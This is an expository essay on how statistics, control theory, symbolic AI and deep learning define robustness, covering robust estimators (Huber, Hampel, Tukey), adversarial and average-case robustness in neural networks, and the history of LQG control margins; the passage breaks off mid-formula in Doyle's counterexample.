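# Why symbolic AI, control theory and machine learning mean different things by robustness

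## What a claim of robustness has to specify

Robustness is the ability of a thing to keep some property while conditions change. The everyday sense is loose. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes a dictionary that defines robust objects and systems as "strong and unlikely to break or fail". Five technical fields needed something stricter, and each wrote its own definition. Statisticians apply the word to conclusions drawn from data. Control engineers apply it to feedback loops, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, which measure a quantity and act to correct it. In symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and plans as explicit logical statements, it usually describes a plan. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, it describes a program. Deep learning researchers apply it to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples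 instead of following written rules.

Nobody can check the claim "this system is robust" on its own, because it leaves out most of what would make it true or false. *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Are bacteria robust?" The answer depends on the species, whether one cares about movement or growth, whether the temperature or the food supply varies, and how one measures the effect. The paper builds on a definition from *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010), which requires a claim to specify the system, the property, the set of perturbations and the measure of invariance. Dividing these four items slightly differently, into five questions, makes it easier to compare fields.

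- What should stay steady? This is the target: an estimate, a stable feedback loop, a valid plan, a correct label.
- What kind of change must it withstand? This is the perturbation.
- Which changes of that kind, how large, and in what combinations? Together they make up the perturbation set.
- How much may the target move and still count as steady? This is the tolerance.
- Does the claim cover every perturbation in the set, or only typical ones?

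Researchers can disagree even about what should be robust. Ginsberg, Parkes and Roy (1998), in *Supermodels and Robustness*, objected that their colleagues in AI were trying to build robust problem solvers when they should have been looking for robust solutions. Lesne (2008), comparing physics with biology, argued that what robustness means depends crucially on the kind of perturbation involved.

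The perturbation set is the easiest of the five to leave unsaid, and omitting it can have serious consequences. Alderson and Doyle recount the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a backup flight computer in case the main one broke down. Shortly after launch, the same software fault crashed both computers, the backup moments before the main one. The design was robust to independent hardware failures but not to a fault that both computers shared. Control theorists guard against this vagueness by convention. According to *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025), a robustness claim in control theory presupposes a bounded set of uncertainties fixed in advance. The paper adds that in parts of biology the word often has no definite mathematical meaning.

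A claim of robustness has to specify how much change it tolerates, because almost nothing stays exactly the same. Schwarze and colleagues replaced "invariant" in the older definition with "insensitive" for that reason. How much change is tolerable depends on what is at stake. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness as the relative stability of a target under interventions on something else. They would allow far less change in a program that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

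### One heating controller, five tests

One example is a single room with an electric heater. An infrared camera on the ceiling photographs the room, and a small neural network estimates the temperature from each picture. The network was trained on such pictures, with true temperatures from five wall thermometers. Every ten minutes, a controller compares the estimate with the desired 20 °C and adjusts the heater's power. A schedule sets which hours of the night the heater runs to warm the room before morning.

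A statistician would ask whether the reference temperature stays accurate when some readings are bad. If four thermometers show 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 °C and the fifth is stuck at 85 °C, the average is a useless 33.0 °C, but the median (the middle value) is 20.1 °C.

A control engineer would ask whether the room still settles at a steady temperature if the heater is stronger, or the temperature readings arrive later, than specified in the design equations.

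A planner would check whether the schedule still works if an hour of heating is lost. If the room needs three hours of heating before six in the morning, a schedule from three to six has no slack, but one from two to five can make up any lost hour between five and six.

A verification engineer would start from a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. In this case, the room must never exceed 25 °C. The engineer would try to prove that the program meets this specification whenever the network's output is within one degree of the true value, and then ask how badly the program can violate it when the network's error is larger.

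A deep learning researcher would add faint noise to the pictures or change them in ways designed to mislead the network, and would also try pictures of rooms unlike those in the training data. The researcher would check whether the output stays within one degree of the true value.

A system can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose somebody sticks a strip of foil on the wall. The foil looks cold to an infrared camera, and the network's output drops six degrees below the true temperature. The controller now holds that output at 20 °C, so the room is actually at 26 °C. The loop is still stable, so the system passes the control engineer's test, but the network fails the deep learning researcher's. The room is also above the 25 °C limit. The verification engineer's proof remains valid, but it doesn't cover this case because its assumption about the network no longer holds.

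Conversely, the controller can fail even when the network's temperature estimates are exactly right. Suppose the designer tuned the controller so that each adjustment removes half of the remaining error. If the real heater is *c* times as strong as the designer assumed, each adjustment multiplies the error by (1 − 0.5*c*). The error shrinks toward zero if that factor is between −1 and 1, which is true for any heater less than four times as strong as assumed. With a heater five times as strong, the factor is −1.5, so the temperature overshoots, then undershoots by more, and the swings grow until the heater reaches its limits.

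Control engineers call the permitted factor a gain margin. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes it alongside the delay margin, the longest delay a loop can take before it becomes unstable. With the heater at its assumed strength, this loop tolerates readings that arrive two adjustments late, but not three. However, the two margins do not guarantee stability when both the heater's strength and the delay change. The loop remains stable if the heater is three times as strong or if readings arrive one adjustment late, but not if both happen together. Each new error then equals the last one minus 1.5 times the one before it, so an initial error of one degree swings to two degrees, then to more than three and a half, and keeps growing. Someone who had tested each change separately could truthfully report that the controller was robust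 to both, even though it would fail when they coincided.

Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that tests of the neural network alone cannot establish it.

Deep learning researchers don't all run the same test either. Zhao reports that most robustness research concerns adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, writes that the word usually refers to immunity to distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a network receives in use. Such a shift can occur when developers train a network on patients from a few hospitals and many other hospitals then adopt it. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*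 (2026) treats both as cases of reliable prediction under specified changes to the input, but separates deliberate attacks from sensor noise, weather and gradual drift.

### Four things called a model

The word "model" also causes much of the confusion between fields. Statisticians use it to mean an assumption about how the data arise, such as that thermometer errors follow a bell curve. Control engineers use it to mean a set of equations for the plant, the physical system being controlled. The multiplication of errors above is a model in this second sense. *A General Approach to Robust Controller Analysis and Synthesis* (2021) notes that these equations may differ from the plant's true dynamics.

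In logic, a model is an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes every required statement true. The heating schedule has six variables, one for each hour after midnight, and any assignment that turns the heater on for exactly three of those hours is a model. The "supermodels" of Ginsberg and colleagues are models in this sense that also have a guarantee of robustness. In machine learning, the model is the trained network that a developer deploys.

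The meaning of "model" affects how the five questions are answered. In statistics and control, a robust method works even when its model is wrong, whereas in logic and machine learning the model itself is supposed to be robust. A control engineer and a machine learning researcher who both promise "robustness to model changes" could therefore be promising unrelated things. The engineer could mean that the controller will keep a room's temperature steady with an unfamiliar heater, and the researcher that results will stay steady after somebody retrains the network.

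### Every perturbation or most of them

A worst-case claim holds for every perturbation in the set. The heater's gain margin is a worst-case claim because the loop stays stable at every strength below four times the assumed value, provided nothing else changes. An average-case claim describes the target's typical behavior, or how often it stays within tolerance. If every case passes, the average is perfect too, but a good average does not rule out individual failures, which can be severe.

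For a network that sorts pictures into classes, Zhao expresses average-case robustness as the probability that a random alteration, drawn from a stated distribution, leaves a picture's label unchanged. Worst-case robustness means that no alteration in the set changes the label.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 229 trained networks under both random noise and deliberate attack. One of them, an image classifier trained in the ordinary way on small photographs in ten classes, labelled 94.85% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With random noise of radius 0.03 added to those pictures, the label stayed correct 97.64% of the time on average. Under the strongest attacks, which search for a damaging alteration instead of drawing one at random, the network labelled 0% of the test pictures correctly. Someone could call this network robust by quoting the 97.64% or defenceless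 by quoting the 0%, without any mistake in measurement.

The average figure also depends on the distribution of the noise. At the larger radius of 0.12, it fell to 47% for uniform noise, which makes all alterations in the range equally likely, and to about 30% for two other standard distributions. A claim about the probability of robustness is therefore also incomplete unless the distribution is specified.

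Zhao considers the average-case view more practical for systems in benign surroundings, where keeping the risk of failure acceptably low is enough. That seems right for sensor noise, but the average-case view doesn't help against an opponent, who will not pick alterations at random. Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training (training a network on the damaging alterations an attack finds) usually improved both figures. In the same image classifier, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack suite from 0% to 46% and average accuracy under light noise to 99.6%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from about 95% to 84%. The 46% is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might find more failures. Establishing a worst-case claim requires a proof, so *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) distinguishes training, which improves robustness,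 from verification, which guarantees it.

All of these figures depend on how the distance between two inputs is measured. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that a "small" perturbation means nothing until someone chooses a metric, a rule for measuring distance. It calls a network locally robust at an input if every other input within a chosen distance receives the same output. For images, a common metric is the largest change to any single pixel. By that metric, faint noise over the whole image is a small change, while the strip of foil is a large one because it alters a few pixels a great deal. A guarantee against the noise would therefore not cover the foil. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel can also count as a large change, though a person would barely notice it.

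Distance is a stand-in for a specification. The heater's owner wants an output close to the room's true temperature, but nobody can write that as a rule about pixels, so researchers instead require that similar pictures get similar outputs. This requirement can mislead in two ways. If the picture changes because the room has warmed by two degrees, the output should change too, and a network that ignored the difference would be wrong. A network can also meet the requirement while being consistently wrong. Zhao counts an altered input as a failure when its label differs from the one the network gave the original. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the altered input's label with the correct one, and they deny that a network that keeps repeating its mistake is robust in any meaningful sense.

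### When each field took up the word

- 1953: the statistician George Box describes some statistical tests as robust because they remain reliable when the data do not follow the bell curve that the tests assume.
- 1977: the word is in the title of a control theory thesis at MIT, which Safonov, in *Publications by Michael G. Safonov*, lists as the basis of his 1980 book on feedback systems.
- 1998: Ginsberg and colleagues propose supermodels in symbolic AI, where "robust problem solvers" are by then an established aim.
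- Late 2000s: researchers in formal methods, who inherit from software engineering an informal idea of programs that cope with invalid inputs, begin to give it mathematical definitions.
- 2013: Christian Szegedy and colleagues report adversarial examples in neural networks, and robustness soon becomes a research topic of its own in deep learning. The textbooks lag behind: Freiesleben and Grote found no entry for the word in the indexes of three influential ones, the latest of them from 2016.

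## Statistics: conclusions that survive false assumptions and bad data

In 1947 George Box, then a statistics student in London, took a summer job with Imperial Chemical Industries near Manchester, in a laboratory that tested rubber and plastics. Its machines bent samples until they broke, or rubbed them to measure how much weight they lost. The standard methods for comparing such results assumed that measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Box (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled doubting both assumptions. A sample breaks at its weakest point, so breaking strengths depend on extremes, which need not follow a bell curve. Successive measurements of wear on the same sample will also resemble each other.

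Box reported in 1953 that the effect of non-normal data depends on the test. A significance test calculates whether a difference between groups is too large to attribute to chance. At the usual 5% level, it should give a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons between groups that don't differ. To test whether two rubbers last equally long on average, a statistician divides the difference between their average lifetimes by the variation expected in that difference. To test whether one rubber's lifetime varies more than the other's, the statistician divides one variance by the other. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A table computed for normal data shows how large a ratio chance alone would produce.

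Tests on means turned out to be far less sensitive to non-normal data than tests on variances. In a test on means, the statistician estimates the scatter from the data, and averages of many values follow the bell curve closely even when single values do not. A test on variances relies on the normal assumption to determine how much a sample variance should fluctuate. The actual fluctuation depends on how often extreme values occur, which statisticians measure by the kurtosis: the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. In large samples, the variance of the sample variance is proportional to the kurtosis minus one. The test assumes a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, has a kurtosis of 6, so the sample variance fluctuates with 2.5 times the variance that the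 test assumes. A test with a stated false alarm rate of 5% then has a real one of about 21%, and collecting more data does not correct this.

Pearson (1931), in *The analysis of variance in cases of non-normal variation*, had already found in sampling experiments that non-normal data affected tests on variances more than tests comparing means. In 1953 Box named the advantage of the tests on means, calling it "this remarkable property of 'robustness' to non-normality", in a sentence quoted by Kafadar (2003) in *John Tukey and Robustness*. Box added that robustness mattered more in practice than a test's power, its ability to detect real differences.

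The finding undermined the common precaution of running Bartlett's variance test before the test on means, which assumes that the groups are equally variable. Box compared this to putting to sea in a rowing boat to find out whether an ocean liner could safely leave port. A referee opposed publishing Box's paper, but Pearson, who edited the journal *Biometrika*, overruled him. In 1960 Howard Levene found a more robust way to compare variances. Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2009) explain in *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory* that he replaced each value with its absolute distance from its group's mean, then applied the test on means to those distances.

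For Box in 1953, robustness meant that a test's false alarm rate stayed about the same when the shape of the error distribution changed. The measurements could all be genuine, and statisticians only began to consider bad data a few years later.

### Two wide errors in a thousand

John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, was more worried about the precision of estimates. In 1960 he published an example that reopened an old dispute over whether to measure spread by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, or by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had recommended the mean absolute deviation. Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that for normal data it is only 88% efficient, meaning that it needs 100 observations to reach the precision that the standard deviation gets from 88. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*,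 points out that Fisher's figure holds only for strictly normal data.

Tukey took a normal distribution and replaced a small share *ε* of it with a second normal distribution that had the same center and three times the standard deviation. A value from the wider distribution counts, on average, three times as much as an ordinary one in the mean absolute deviation. In the variance it counts nine times as much, and in the fourth powers that govern how much the standard deviation fluctuates, 81 times. In large samples, the efficiency of the mean absolute deviation relative to the standard deviation is therefore

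[3(1 + 80*ε*)/(1 + 8*ε*)² − 1]/4 divided by [π(1 + 8*ε*)/(2(1 + 2*ε*)²) − 1].

With no contamination, this gives Fisher's 88%. It rises to 144% at 1% contamination and 203% at 5%, where the standard deviation needs about twice as much data as the mean deviation for the same precision. The ranking reverses at a contamination of 0.0018, or about two observations in a thousand. Kafadar gives Tukey's own figure as 0.018 and credits the correction to Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician.

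Nobody would notice contamination this slight. In a clean normal sample of a thousand, an average of 2.7 values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and two observations from the wider distribution add only about 0.6 to that average. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, others had used mixtures of normal distributions before Tukey, but his decisive insight was how badly a seemingly negligible departure could damage a standard method.

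Real data usually contain far more bad values than two in a thousand. Hampel collected reports of error rates, including 8–12% gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical data and 5% certain errors, plus 2% suspected, in routine readings of seismograms. He concluded that 5–10% of values were typically wrong. With 10% of Tukey's mild contamination, the mean falls to about 70% efficiency as an estimate of the center, below the median. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest 6% of values before averaging, stays above roughly 95% efficiency at every contamination level from zero to 10%.

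### Huber's game against nature

Tukey had compared a few known methods under one kind of contamination. In 1964 Huber asked which method would be best if the contamination could take any symmetric form. He treated the problem as a game. The statistician chooses an estimator of the center. An imaginary opponent, whom game theorists call Nature, then chooses a distribution *H*, and the data come from

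*F* = (1 − *ε*)*Φ* + *εH*,

where *Φ* is the normal distribution. The statistician loses an amount equal to the estimator's variance in large samples. A minimax estimator is one that makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be.

Huber searched among estimators that choose the center *T* so as to minimize the sum of *ρ*(*x* − *T*) over all observations *x*, where the loss function *ρ* sets the penalty for a distance *t* between an observation and *T*. Squaring the distance leads to the mean, and taking its absolute value leads to the median. The minimax solution joins the two:

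- *ρ*(*t*) = *t*²/2 when |*t*| is less than a threshold *k*
- *ρ*(*t*) = *k*|*t*| − *k*²/2 when |*t*| is *k* or more

Observations within *k* of the estimate therefore influence it in proportion to their distance, as they do with the mean. Beyond *k*, their influence stops growing. The threshold depends on *ε*. For 5% contamination, it is 1.4 standard deviations of the good data, and the variance is then at most 1.26 times what the mean would achieve on clean data. The same level of contamination can make the variance of the ordinary mean arbitrarily large. If the data are clean, the estimate's variance is about 5% higher than the mean's.

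Nature's best reply is a surprisingly mild distribution, normal in the middle with exponential tails that are much shorter than those of many distributions statisticians use to represent wild data. Values far past the threshold affect the estimate no more than those just past it, so Nature gains nothing by moving them further out. Hampel describes the outcome as a saddle point. The estimator is the best one for the least favorable distribution and does even better against every other distribution allowed.

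This is a true worst-case claim over an explicit set of perturbations. But the set includes only symmetric *H*, so bad values make the estimate noisier without biasing it. The worst-case distribution is also fixed before the sample is drawn, so it cannot depend on the data. Optimizing against the worst distribution in a set later became its own subject, distributionally robust optimization.

### A slipped decimal point

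Frank Hampel, another of the field's founders, introduced two measures that apply to almost any estimator. He illustrated robust estimation with a famous sample that compares how much extra sleep ten patients got from each of two drugs. The differences, in hours, were 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. Their mean is 1.58 and their median is 1.30. Textbooks had long used these numbers as an example of normally distributed data, although 4.6 is far from the rest.

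Suppose someone enters 4.6 as 46. The mean jumps to 5.72 hours, higher than any patient's true value, while the median stays at 1.30. A variant of Huber's estimator gives 1.38 both before and after the mistake, because it limits how much influence an extreme value can have, and 4.6 was already at that limit.

Hampel's influence function (he called it the influence curve) describes the effect of a tiny share of contamination at a single point *x*. If *T*(*F*) is the estimate for a distribution *F*, and *δ* is a distribution concentrated entirely at *x*, the influence of *x* is the limit of

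[*T*((1 − *ε*)*F* + *εδ*) − *T*(*F*)]/*ε*

as *ε* shrinks to zero. For the mean, this is just the distance from *x* to the mean, so it has no upper limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it never exceeds 1.25 in either direction. For Huber's estimator, it grows with *x* up to the threshold and is flat from there on.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far off. A single bad value can do this to a mean, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. A mean that trims 10% from each end has a breakdown point of 10%, and the median's is 50%, the highest that a sensible estimator of the center can have.

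An estimator with a high breakdown point can still give a badly wrong answer. If the four lowest of the ten sleep values change to 46, the two middle values become 2.4 and 4.6, and the median rises from 1.30 to 3.5. The median has not broken down, since making the four bad values even larger would have no further effect. With a fifth bad value, there is no limit to how far the median can move. Hampel himself called the breakdown point a weak measure, though an important one, and Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a value near 50% was as foolish as settling for one below 5%.

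Tukey eventually used different words for changes to a population, such as his two in a thousand, and changes to a sample, such as one retyped number. In Huber's account, an estimate is robust if its distribution in large samples hardly changes when the underlying population changes slightly, and resistant if its value hardly changes when the sample in hand changes slightly. A slight change to a sample can mean large errors in a few values or small errors, such as rounding, in all of them. Tukey came to prefer resistance because he liked to reason about the data he had and distrusted hypothetical populations. A theorem of Hampel's implies that the two properties coincide for most practical purposes.

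Both words assume that the analyst cares about the bulk of the data. In Hampel's counterexample, a few enormous incomes are real and contribute heavily to the average, so a method that limits their influence would give the wrong answer to anyone who needs that average. Robust methods cannot distinguish an extreme value that is a mistake from one that is the most important fact in the sample.

### Changing the model or changing the procedure

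By the late 1970s, most research on robustness concerned estimators like Huber's. Box, who had introduced the word, thought this was a mistake. In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), he defined robustness as a property of procedures whose answers are insensitive to departures from ideal assumptions "of a kind which occur in practice". Tukey could have accepted that definition, but he and Box disagreed over the remedy. Tukey wanted to change the procedure by trimming extreme observations or giving them less weight. Box wanted to leave the data alone, keep classical estimation methods, and improve the model until it described the data adequately.

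Huber reports that Box and Tukey argued about this at the meeting, and that Box reminded Tukey that Box had invented the term and could define it however he wanted. The organizer asked Tukey to state his position, and the statement he wrote that night went into the proceedings word for word. Tukey advised people to use some robust method, and thought it hardly mattered which. He also advised them to routinely run a classical method beside it, and to think hard whenever the two results differ enough to matter.

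Box had a serious argument. People who give less weight to extreme values do so because they believe that real errors have long tails, and he wanted them to state that belief where others could criticize it. His own approach adds a parameter *β* to the model for each suspected departure, such as tails that are longer or shorter than normal. The analyst works out what the data *y* imply about the quantity of interest *θ* for each value of *β*, then averages the results according to how plausible each value is:

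*p*(*θ* | *y*) = ∫ *p*(*θ* | *β*, *y*) *p*(*β* | *y*) d*β*

Box tried this on Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, each pair containing one self-fertilized and one cross-fertilized plant. The conclusion about the average difference in height varied considerably with the assumed tails of the distribution. But even 15 pairs were enough to make the most discrepant shapes implausible, so the averaged answer changed only moderately.

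He also objected that outliers were getting all the attention. In one study of 55 quarterly values of the *Financial Times* share index, researchers had found that British car production six quarters earlier and commodity prices seven quarters earlier seemed to predict the index with high statistical significance. When Box and Paul Newbold allowed for the correlation between successive errors, both effects vanished, and the current share price was a better forecast. Trimming outliers would not have helped, because none of the individual values was wrong.

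Hampel had already objected in 1973 that some Bayesian work in this style merely replaced simple models with more complicated ones that were equally strict. An enlarged model protects only against the departures that somebody thought to include. Box conceded that nobody can provide for everything in advance, and recommended checking the results for signs of trouble and revising the model repeatedly. He also admitted that small samples leave the analyst dependent on prior knowledge. In effect, Tukey and Box were protecting against different perturbation sets. Tukey's procedures can withstand a limited share of arbitrarily bad values from any source, but offer little protection against dependence between the good ones. Box's models can handle that dependence if the analyst suspects it.

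### Many measurements at once

The sleep data consist of one number per patient. Modern datasets often record thousands of numbers per observation, and the median does not extend easily to so many dimensions. The simplest approach is to take the median of each measurement separately. If 1% of the data is bad, each median can be off by about 0.013 standard deviations, which is harmless on its own. But the combined error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so across 10,000 independent measurements, the estimate can be 1.3 standard deviations from the true center.

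Tukey proposed a better generalization. His multivariate median is a point that maximizes the smallest number of observations any flat cut through it can leave on one side. It resists bad data well but takes prohibitively long to compute in high dimensions. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), this conflict between robustness and computation had long troubled statisticians and also affected robust measures of spread.

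Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave a computationally tractable method called filtering. Their perturbation set is harsher than Huber's, because the opponent may inspect the data and then replace a share *ε* of the observations with anything. Machine learning researchers worry about a similar opponent in what they call data poisoning. Filtering relies on the fact that a few bad points cannot shift the mean far without noticeably increasing the variance. To move the mean by a distance *d*, they must lie on average about *d*/*ε* away in that direction, which adds roughly *d*²/*ε* to the variance there. If 1% of the points move the mean by one standard deviation, they must be about 100 standard deviations out, and the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 100.

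The algorithm therefore finds the direction in which the data vary most, which a computer can do quickly. If the variance in that direction is close to that of clean data, the ordinary mean is safe to use. Otherwise the algorithm removes points suspiciously far out in that direction and starts again. The remaining error depends on the share of bad data and no longer on the number of dimensions.

Filtering works only if the analyst knows roughly how much clean data should vary. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses four methods that gradually reduce the weight of suspicious observations instead of deleting them. If the analyst knows how the clean data vary, or knows that they vary equally in all directions, these methods achieve the best possible rate of error even when the analyst doesn't know how long the tails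 are. If the pattern of variation is arbitrary and unknown, the methods have an additional error proportional to the square root of the fraction of bad data. With 1% bad data, that is around 0.1 standard deviations, ignoring constants. For clean data with moderately short tails (a bounded fourth moment), the theoretical limit is nearer 0.03. Earlier results in complexity theory suggest that no fast algorithm can close this gap.

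The same paper's guarantees hold only while the methods discount less than a third of the data. Earlier work showed that at a third or more, an algorithm of this kind can settle on a solution arbitrarily far from the best one, and Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in their experiments. In one dimension, the median can withstand corruption of almost half the data.

Other researchers have assumed a weaker opponent. In *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026), the opponent chooses where to center each bad observation, but the observation then receives the same kind of random noise as the good data. Under this restriction, the error can shrink to zero as the sample grows, whereas unrestricted corruption leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

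Most of this work produces an estimate without a margin of error. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) is the first systematic study of how to construct a region that contains the true center with a stated probability when the share of bad data is unknown. Not knowing that share makes the region larger, and the size of the increase is closely tied to the computational difficulty of the problem.

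## Control theory: feedback loops that stay stable when the model is wrong

In a feedback loop, the controller acts on what it measures and its action changes the next measurement, so an error can come back larger than it started. A bad thermometer reading can also spoil a statistician's estimate, but the estimate doesn't affect the next reading. Engineers accept the danger of growing errors because feedback also corrects for disturbances and for mistakes in their model of the system being controlled.

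Whether an error grows depends on its size and timing when it returns from a trip around the loop. A small oscillation will sustain itself if it returns at full strength just when the correction reinforces it. The gain margin from the heating example limits how much stronger the loop can get, and the phase margin limits how much extra delay it can have. Engineers measure the phase margin in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. For an oscillation that repeats once a second, a phase margin of 60 degrees allows an extra delay of a sixth of a second.

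By the 1940s, Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode had developed graphs from which an engineer could read the gain and phase margins. The US military later wrote margins into its specifications for flight controls, to allow for modeling errors, wear, manufacturing tolerances and faulty maintenance. For an aircraft with several feedback loops, the specifications required engineers to vary one loop at a time and hold the others at their nominal values. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, objected that real changes are not confined to one loop. When an aircraft climbs or speeds up, all its control surfaces become more or less effective at once.

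### The optimal controller and the submarine

In the 1960s, academic control theorists turned from margins to optimality. Their main achievement was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which two groups developed independently in 1961. The designer describes the plant by linear equations, assumes that all noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), and chooses a cost that adds up squared errors and squared control effort. The theory then gives the controller that minimizes the expected cost. One part of this controller, the Kalman filter, uses noisy sensor readings to estimate the plant's state (the variables, such as position and speed, that determine how the plant will move next). The other part, the linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator, multiplies those estimates by fixed gains to compute the control signal.

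The LQG controller is optimal for the nominal model, and its cost function doesn't account for any other plant. Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran complained in 1971 that LQG theory ignored an essential requirement, that a system should remain stable when its loop gains change in any combination. Few people took notice. By 1975, most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods, according to Safonov and Fan's *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (1997).

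The theory ran into trouble when people applied it to realistic problems. A classified study produced an LQG controller for the Trident submarine, but in simulations with moderately rough seas, the submarine unexpectedly surfaced. Michael Athans of MIT, a leading advocate of LQG, consulted on the project. In *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124* (1984), he dates his work on it to 1973 and explains part of what went wrong. Large disturbances pushed one of the control surfaces to its limit, and the submarine oscillated while it stayed there. A control surface at its limit doesn't respond to a stronger command, so the effect resembles a loss of gain. Athans realized that nobody knew how much loss of gain an LQG design with several controls could withstand.

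The second disappointment was a study of the F-8C Crusader, a jet that NASA used to test digital flight controls. *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, by Athans, Greene and colleagues, used linear models for 16 combinations of speed and altitude, each with its own LQG controller. Several controllers ran in parallel, and their commands were weighted by the estimated probability that each model was correct. The real aircraft would never exactly match any of the models, and two NASA reports gave different numbers for the same equations. A controller designed for one flight condition could make the aircraft unstable in another. The preliminary paper of 1975 still judged the overall performance in simulation to be very good, but the fuller paper of 1977, which Safonov and Fan quote, reported "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need to modify the design with common sense.

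### Davison's robustness and Safonov's

Safonov and Fan credit Edward Davison with introducing the word "robust" to control theory in 1976, although a paper he wrote with A. Goldenberg the year before already had "robust control" in its title. Davison wanted to keep a quantity at its desired value despite certain disturbances. He called a controller robust if the error still shrank to zero after the plant changed, as long as the change did not make the loop unstable.

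The heating controller described earlier has this property. It still brings the room to 20 °C when the heater is three times as strong as the designer assumed, or when there is a steady draught from a window. With a heater five times as strong, the loop is unstable, so Davison's definition does not cover this case.

Michael Safonov, then Athans's student, defined robustness in terms of stability. In *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, Safonov and Athans (1977) called a regulator robust if it remained stable under large variations in the plant, including some that were nonlinear or changed over time. This second meaning became dominant. The credit to Safonov comes from an editorial he co-wrote, but Athans's history also describes Safonov's results as a turning point.

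### Margins for a controller that knows the state

Some encouraging theorems came first. They concern the LQ regulator alone, when it receives the exact state and needs no Kalman filter.

Engineers represent a loop's response to an oscillation as a point in the complex plane. Its distance from the origin is the gain, and its angle is the phase. As the frequency *ω* varies, the point *g*(*jω*) traces a curve. If the curve passes through −1, an oscillation at that frequency returns unchanged in size and sustains itself. Rudolf Kalman showed in 1964 that for an LQ regulator with one control input, the curve always stays at least a distance of 1 from that point:

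|1 + *g*(*jω*)| ≥ 1 for every *ω*.

The curve therefore never enters a disc that covers the real axis from −2 to 0. Multiplying the gain by *k* stretches the curve, and a point can land on −1 only if it started at −1/*k*. For any *k* above one half, −1/*k* is inside the disc, where the curve has no points, so the gain can fall by up to 50% or rise without limit. A change in phase rotates the curve around the origin, so only points at a distance of 1 from the origin can reach −1. Any such points on the curve are outside the disc and must rotate at least 60 degrees to reach −1, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

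Athans's student P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that the gain margins hold in every control channel at once, and Safonov and Athans added the phase margin. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that this guarantee can disappear almost entirely if the cost function contains products of different control signals instead of penalizing each signal separately. The guarantee covers simultaneous changes in all the gains, or in all the phases, but not changes in gains and phases at the same time. The heating controller failed under such a combination, when the heater was stronger and the reading was late.

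The guarantee also would not have covered the problem that prompted the research, because a control surface stuck at its limit can lose much more than half of its effective gain. Lehtomaki and colleagues describe another design method that allows the gain to fall to zero, but it works only if the plant is stable without control.

### Doyle's counterexample

Sensors rarely measure the complete state, so most practical designs need a Kalman filter to estimate it. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that adding the filter leaves no guaranteed margins.

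His plant has two state variables, and a prime marks a rate of change:

- *x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*
- *x*₂′ = *x*₂ + *mu* + *w*
- *y* = *x*₁ + *v*

Without control, *x*₁ and *x*₂ both grow exponentially. The control signal is *u*, and *m* is the actuator's strength, which is 1 in the nominal model. A random disturbance *w* of intensity *σ* affects both variables. The only measurement is *y*, which includes sensor noise *v* of intensity 1. The controller should minimize the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², where a larger *q* gives errors more weight relative to effort.

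If the controller knows the state, the best choice is *u* = −*f*(*x*₁ + *x*₂), with *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The loop is stable whenever *mf* is greater than 2. Since *f* is always above 4, the actuator can lose half its strength or gain any amount without destabilizing the loop, as the theorems guarantee. With *f* = 20, it can lose almost 90%.

The Kalman filter has to work out both variables from *y*. It runs a copy of the nominal equations and continually compares the predicted measurement with the real one. It then corrects both estimates in proportion to the difference, with a gain of *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). The complete system now has four variables: the two real ones and the two estimates. It is stable only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive. Two of those coefficients depend on *m*:

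- *f* + *d* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*fd*
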